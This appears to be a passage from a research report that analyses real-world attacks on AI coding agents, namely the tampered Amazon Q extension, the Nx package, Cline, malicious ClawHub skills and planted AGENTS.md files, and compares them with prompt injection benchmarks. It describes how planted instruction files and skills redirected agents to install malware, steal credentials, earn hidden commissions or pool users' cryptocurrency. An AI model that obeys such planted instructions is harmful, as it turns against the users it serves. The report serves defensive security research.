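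A syntax error stopped the code in the tampered Amazon Q extension from running, so the agent never received the data-wiping request. By a strict definition this was a failed attempt rather than an incident, since nobody exploited an agent. The outcome would have been the same whether Amazon Q's attack success rate was 1% or 99%. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that Amazon had been distributing the tampered version for six days when outside researchers raised the alarm.

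In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack that got further. Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start and treat its contents as instructions. On a Forever customer's computer, an agent started in the Downloads folder, read a planted AGENTS.md file and tried to install a known malicious package. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation, so the attack diverted the agent but didn't achieve its goal. Headlines about agents running malware fit Forever's later tests better than this incident.

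David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever couldn't determine how the AGENTS.md file got into the Downloads folder. Forever showed that a web page can save such a file without a click, which is a possible but unconfirmed explanation. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's command more than 90% of the time in Forever's tests. About half of Forever's customers had started a coding agent in Downloads, and Claude Code alone had started there more than 1,300 times.

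These last figures are rare data on one part of exposure, how often agents start in a folder that could contain a hostile file. They don't show how often such a file is there. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked Forever's figures and that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents. The article also reports that in September, Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md files when a folder has no CLAUDE.md, its own instruction file. That change exposed more users to this attack even if the model stayed the same.

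### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw's users can add skills to the agent from a marketplace called ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills in early 2026 and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 required users to first install a program that was actually malware for stealing data from Macs. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), by February 5 researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish skills for free.

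An installed skill is itself a set of instructions, so attackers seldom had to make the model abandon the ones it already had. They did have to persuade people to install the skill, so they imitated the names of popular skills and inflated download numbers and ratings. Some attackers also used their skills to ask the user to run the harmful program, so it is hard to say how many of these attacks exploited the agent and how many only deceived the user.

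ClawHub responded by screening skills automatically, but Unit 42 still found five malicious ones available between February and May. Two of them used agents in ways that ordinary malware doesn't. One made the agent recommend financial products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price.

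None of these accounts gives the number of victims, and download counts are no substitute because the attackers inflated them. Even the number of malicious skills depends on which scanner is used. *After the Party* (2026) reports that three security scanners disagreed about 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked.

### What a benchmark would have anticipated

The table compares the five cases.

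| Case | Way in | Did the model have to depart from its instructions? | Permissions that mattered | Known damage | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Tampered software release | No, the code would have posed as the user | Deleting files and cloud resources | None, because the code failed to run | Outside researchers noticed it |
| Nx, August 2025 | Tampered software package | No, but it could refuse | Reading the user's files, with approval steps off | Over 2,000 secrets, fewer than 100 of them through AI tools | A security company's scanner flagged it |
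| Cline, February 2026 | Probably an issue posted on GitHub | Yes | Running commands, and files shared with the publishing job | About 4,000 downloads of an unwanted but harmless program | A researcher published the flaw eight days before the tampered release |
| OpenClaw skills, from January 2026 | Add-ons that users installed | Usually no | Broad access to files, credentials and the shell | Unknown | A security company audited the marketplace |
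| AGENTS.md, October 2026 | A planted instruction file, by an unknown route | No, agents follow such files by design | Installing packages | None, because monitoring software blocked it | The same monitoring software |

Of these cases, a standard prompt injection benchmark would have covered only the Cline attack, and only its first step. In 2025 WASP had already tested agents on issues containing malicious instructions in a copy of GitLab, but its tests end when the agent completes the attacker's task on the website. They don't include a publishing job that shares files with the agent, and it was through such a job that the attacker could reach Cline's users.

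RAS-Eval covers malicious skills, but its current version tests models from 2026, so it probably came too late to count as a forecast. It also leaves out the step of getting people to install the skill, which took much of the OpenClaw attackers' effort.

The other three cases match the benchmarks less closely. In the Amazon Q and Nx attacks, malicious software posed as the user, so a test of whether the agent refuses harmful requests would be more relevant than one with hostile emails. The agent reads AGENTS.md files before it starts work, as it does tool descriptions, but AgentDojo, WASP and RAS-Eval don't put attacks in such files.

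In four of the five cases, the attacker used a channel that the agent is supposed to obey. A model can become very good at ignoring commands in web pages and emails without becoming any safer against these four attacks. Limits on what the agent may do would help in all five cases, though in the Nx attack the malware tried to switch them off.

Vulnerability research came closer than the benchmarks to predicting the attack on Cline. Khan notes that the company Aikido Security had already described the same kind of mistake in other projects' automated workflows. Research may also have helped the attacker, because the failures in Cline's nightly job showed signs of a tool Khan had published.

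### Why incident counts mislead

Collections of incidents have no denominator, so they can't show how often agents are exploited. Two cases in 2025 and three in 2026 don't show that agents became more dangerous, because people also used them more, and more security companies may have been looking for such cases.

Outsiders probably never learn about most cases. Researchers could study the Nx attack because the attackers posted the stolen data publicly, and they could reconstruct part of the Cline attack because GitHub keeps public records of issues. A thief who made an email assistant forward a file might leave no public trace. So the fact that none of these five cases involves an email assistant or a browser agent is weak evidence that criminals don't target them. Five reports would imply ten cases if outsiders hear about half of them, and 5,000 if they hear about one in 1,000.

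Security companies also decide much of what gets reported. Koi, Forever Security and the company behind the Nx scanner all sell protection against the kinds of attack they described. Such companies have good reason to publish alarming cases, and they find attacks mainly where their products monitor. Their reports can still be accurate, and Forever's product did block a real installation.

Collections also use different rules for what to include. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an academic study of multi-step attacks, covers "promptware", meaning text, images or audio designed to make a language model behave maliciously. Because this definition depends on what the input does, both researchers' demonstrations and actual thefts can qualify. The study divides attacks into seven stages, from getting hostile text into the model to spreading through other systems and achieving the attacker's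 goal. The Cline case fits this sequence fairly well, but the Nx case doesn't, because ordinary malware was already running on the victim's computer before the first prompt. By the study's own account, its stages don't cover every attack.

Other collections mix agents that criminals exploited with agents that criminals used as tools. Check Point Research describes an intruder who used Claude Code to break into systems holding tax records, patient files and other government data. The intruder wrote 1,088 prompts, and the AI executed 5,317 commands. The agent was the intruder's own, so counting this case alongside Cline would not help estimate how often outsiders take over other people's agents.

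Duplicate reports can also inflate the number of attacks. The AI Incident Database entry for Cline includes reports from StepSecurity, the security company Socket, Cline and Khan. Someone who counted reports instead of incidents would count this attack at least four times.

Counts of malicious files have further weaknesses. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) reports that JFrog found 42 repositories containing malicious AGENTS.md files in late October. These are attempts, like the injections that researchers found on web pages, and the count doesn't show how many victims there were, if any. Automated searches also produce false alarms. Workloft's scanner caught all ten test files that its developers had planted, but it also flagged 3 of their 116 genuine files, all harmless. If malicious files are rare, most of the files such a scanner flags will be harmless.

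### Testing the three kinds of prediction

There are far too few case reports to test a forecast of how often exploitation happens. The Nx case provides a success rate for one attack, but nobody knows how many agents encounter such attacks in a year. The success rate is also a poor guide to losses. Datadog describes a September 2025 attack on other npm packages in which victims downloaded malicious versions more than 2.5 million times but reportedly lost only about $500. Far fewer people had their data stolen in the Nx attack, but the damage was much greater.

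Rankings are almost as hard to test, because some products are much more popular than others. Wiz found that about half of the Nx victims had at least one of the three AI tools. Most of those had Claude, while roughly 15% had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. Even if all three were equally easy to exploit, a list of compromised machines would make Claude look the worst. A fair comparison needs the success rate for each tool, and GitGuardian gives only the combined 26%. Wiz reports that Gemini refused less often than Claude, which agrees with the Claude models' better results in Gray Swan's tests. However, Gemini's folder limits stopped some requests the model had accepted.

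Cline's agent was exploited even though it ran on the most robust model in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. This would be evidence against the contest's ranking only if a weaker model had done as well or better in the same position, and no such comparison exists. Cline's maintainers had let strangers give instructions to an agent that could run commands. A more robust model might have made the attack harder, but Cline's solution was to remove the agent.

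The cases are more informative about types of attack. Researchers anticipated the type used against Cline: Greshake and colleagues had listed code repositories as a way to deliver injections three years earlier, and WASP had tested injections placed in issues. Researchers were less successful at predicting attacks through tampered software and trusted instruction files, which most prompt injection benchmarks leave out. Only one of the five cases is a probable ordinary indirect injection, which is too little evidence to estimate what share of real attacks the benchmarks cover.

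The cases also suggest which attackers' goals deserve more testing. The Nx attack and most of the malicious skills were meant to steal credentials, which would be a natural goal for anyone attacking a programmer's agent. The skill that earned commissions is closer to StakeBench's shopping attacks, because the agent was still doing roughly what its user had asked. Such an attack could continue for months without the user noticing, and its victims might never appear in any collection of incidents.
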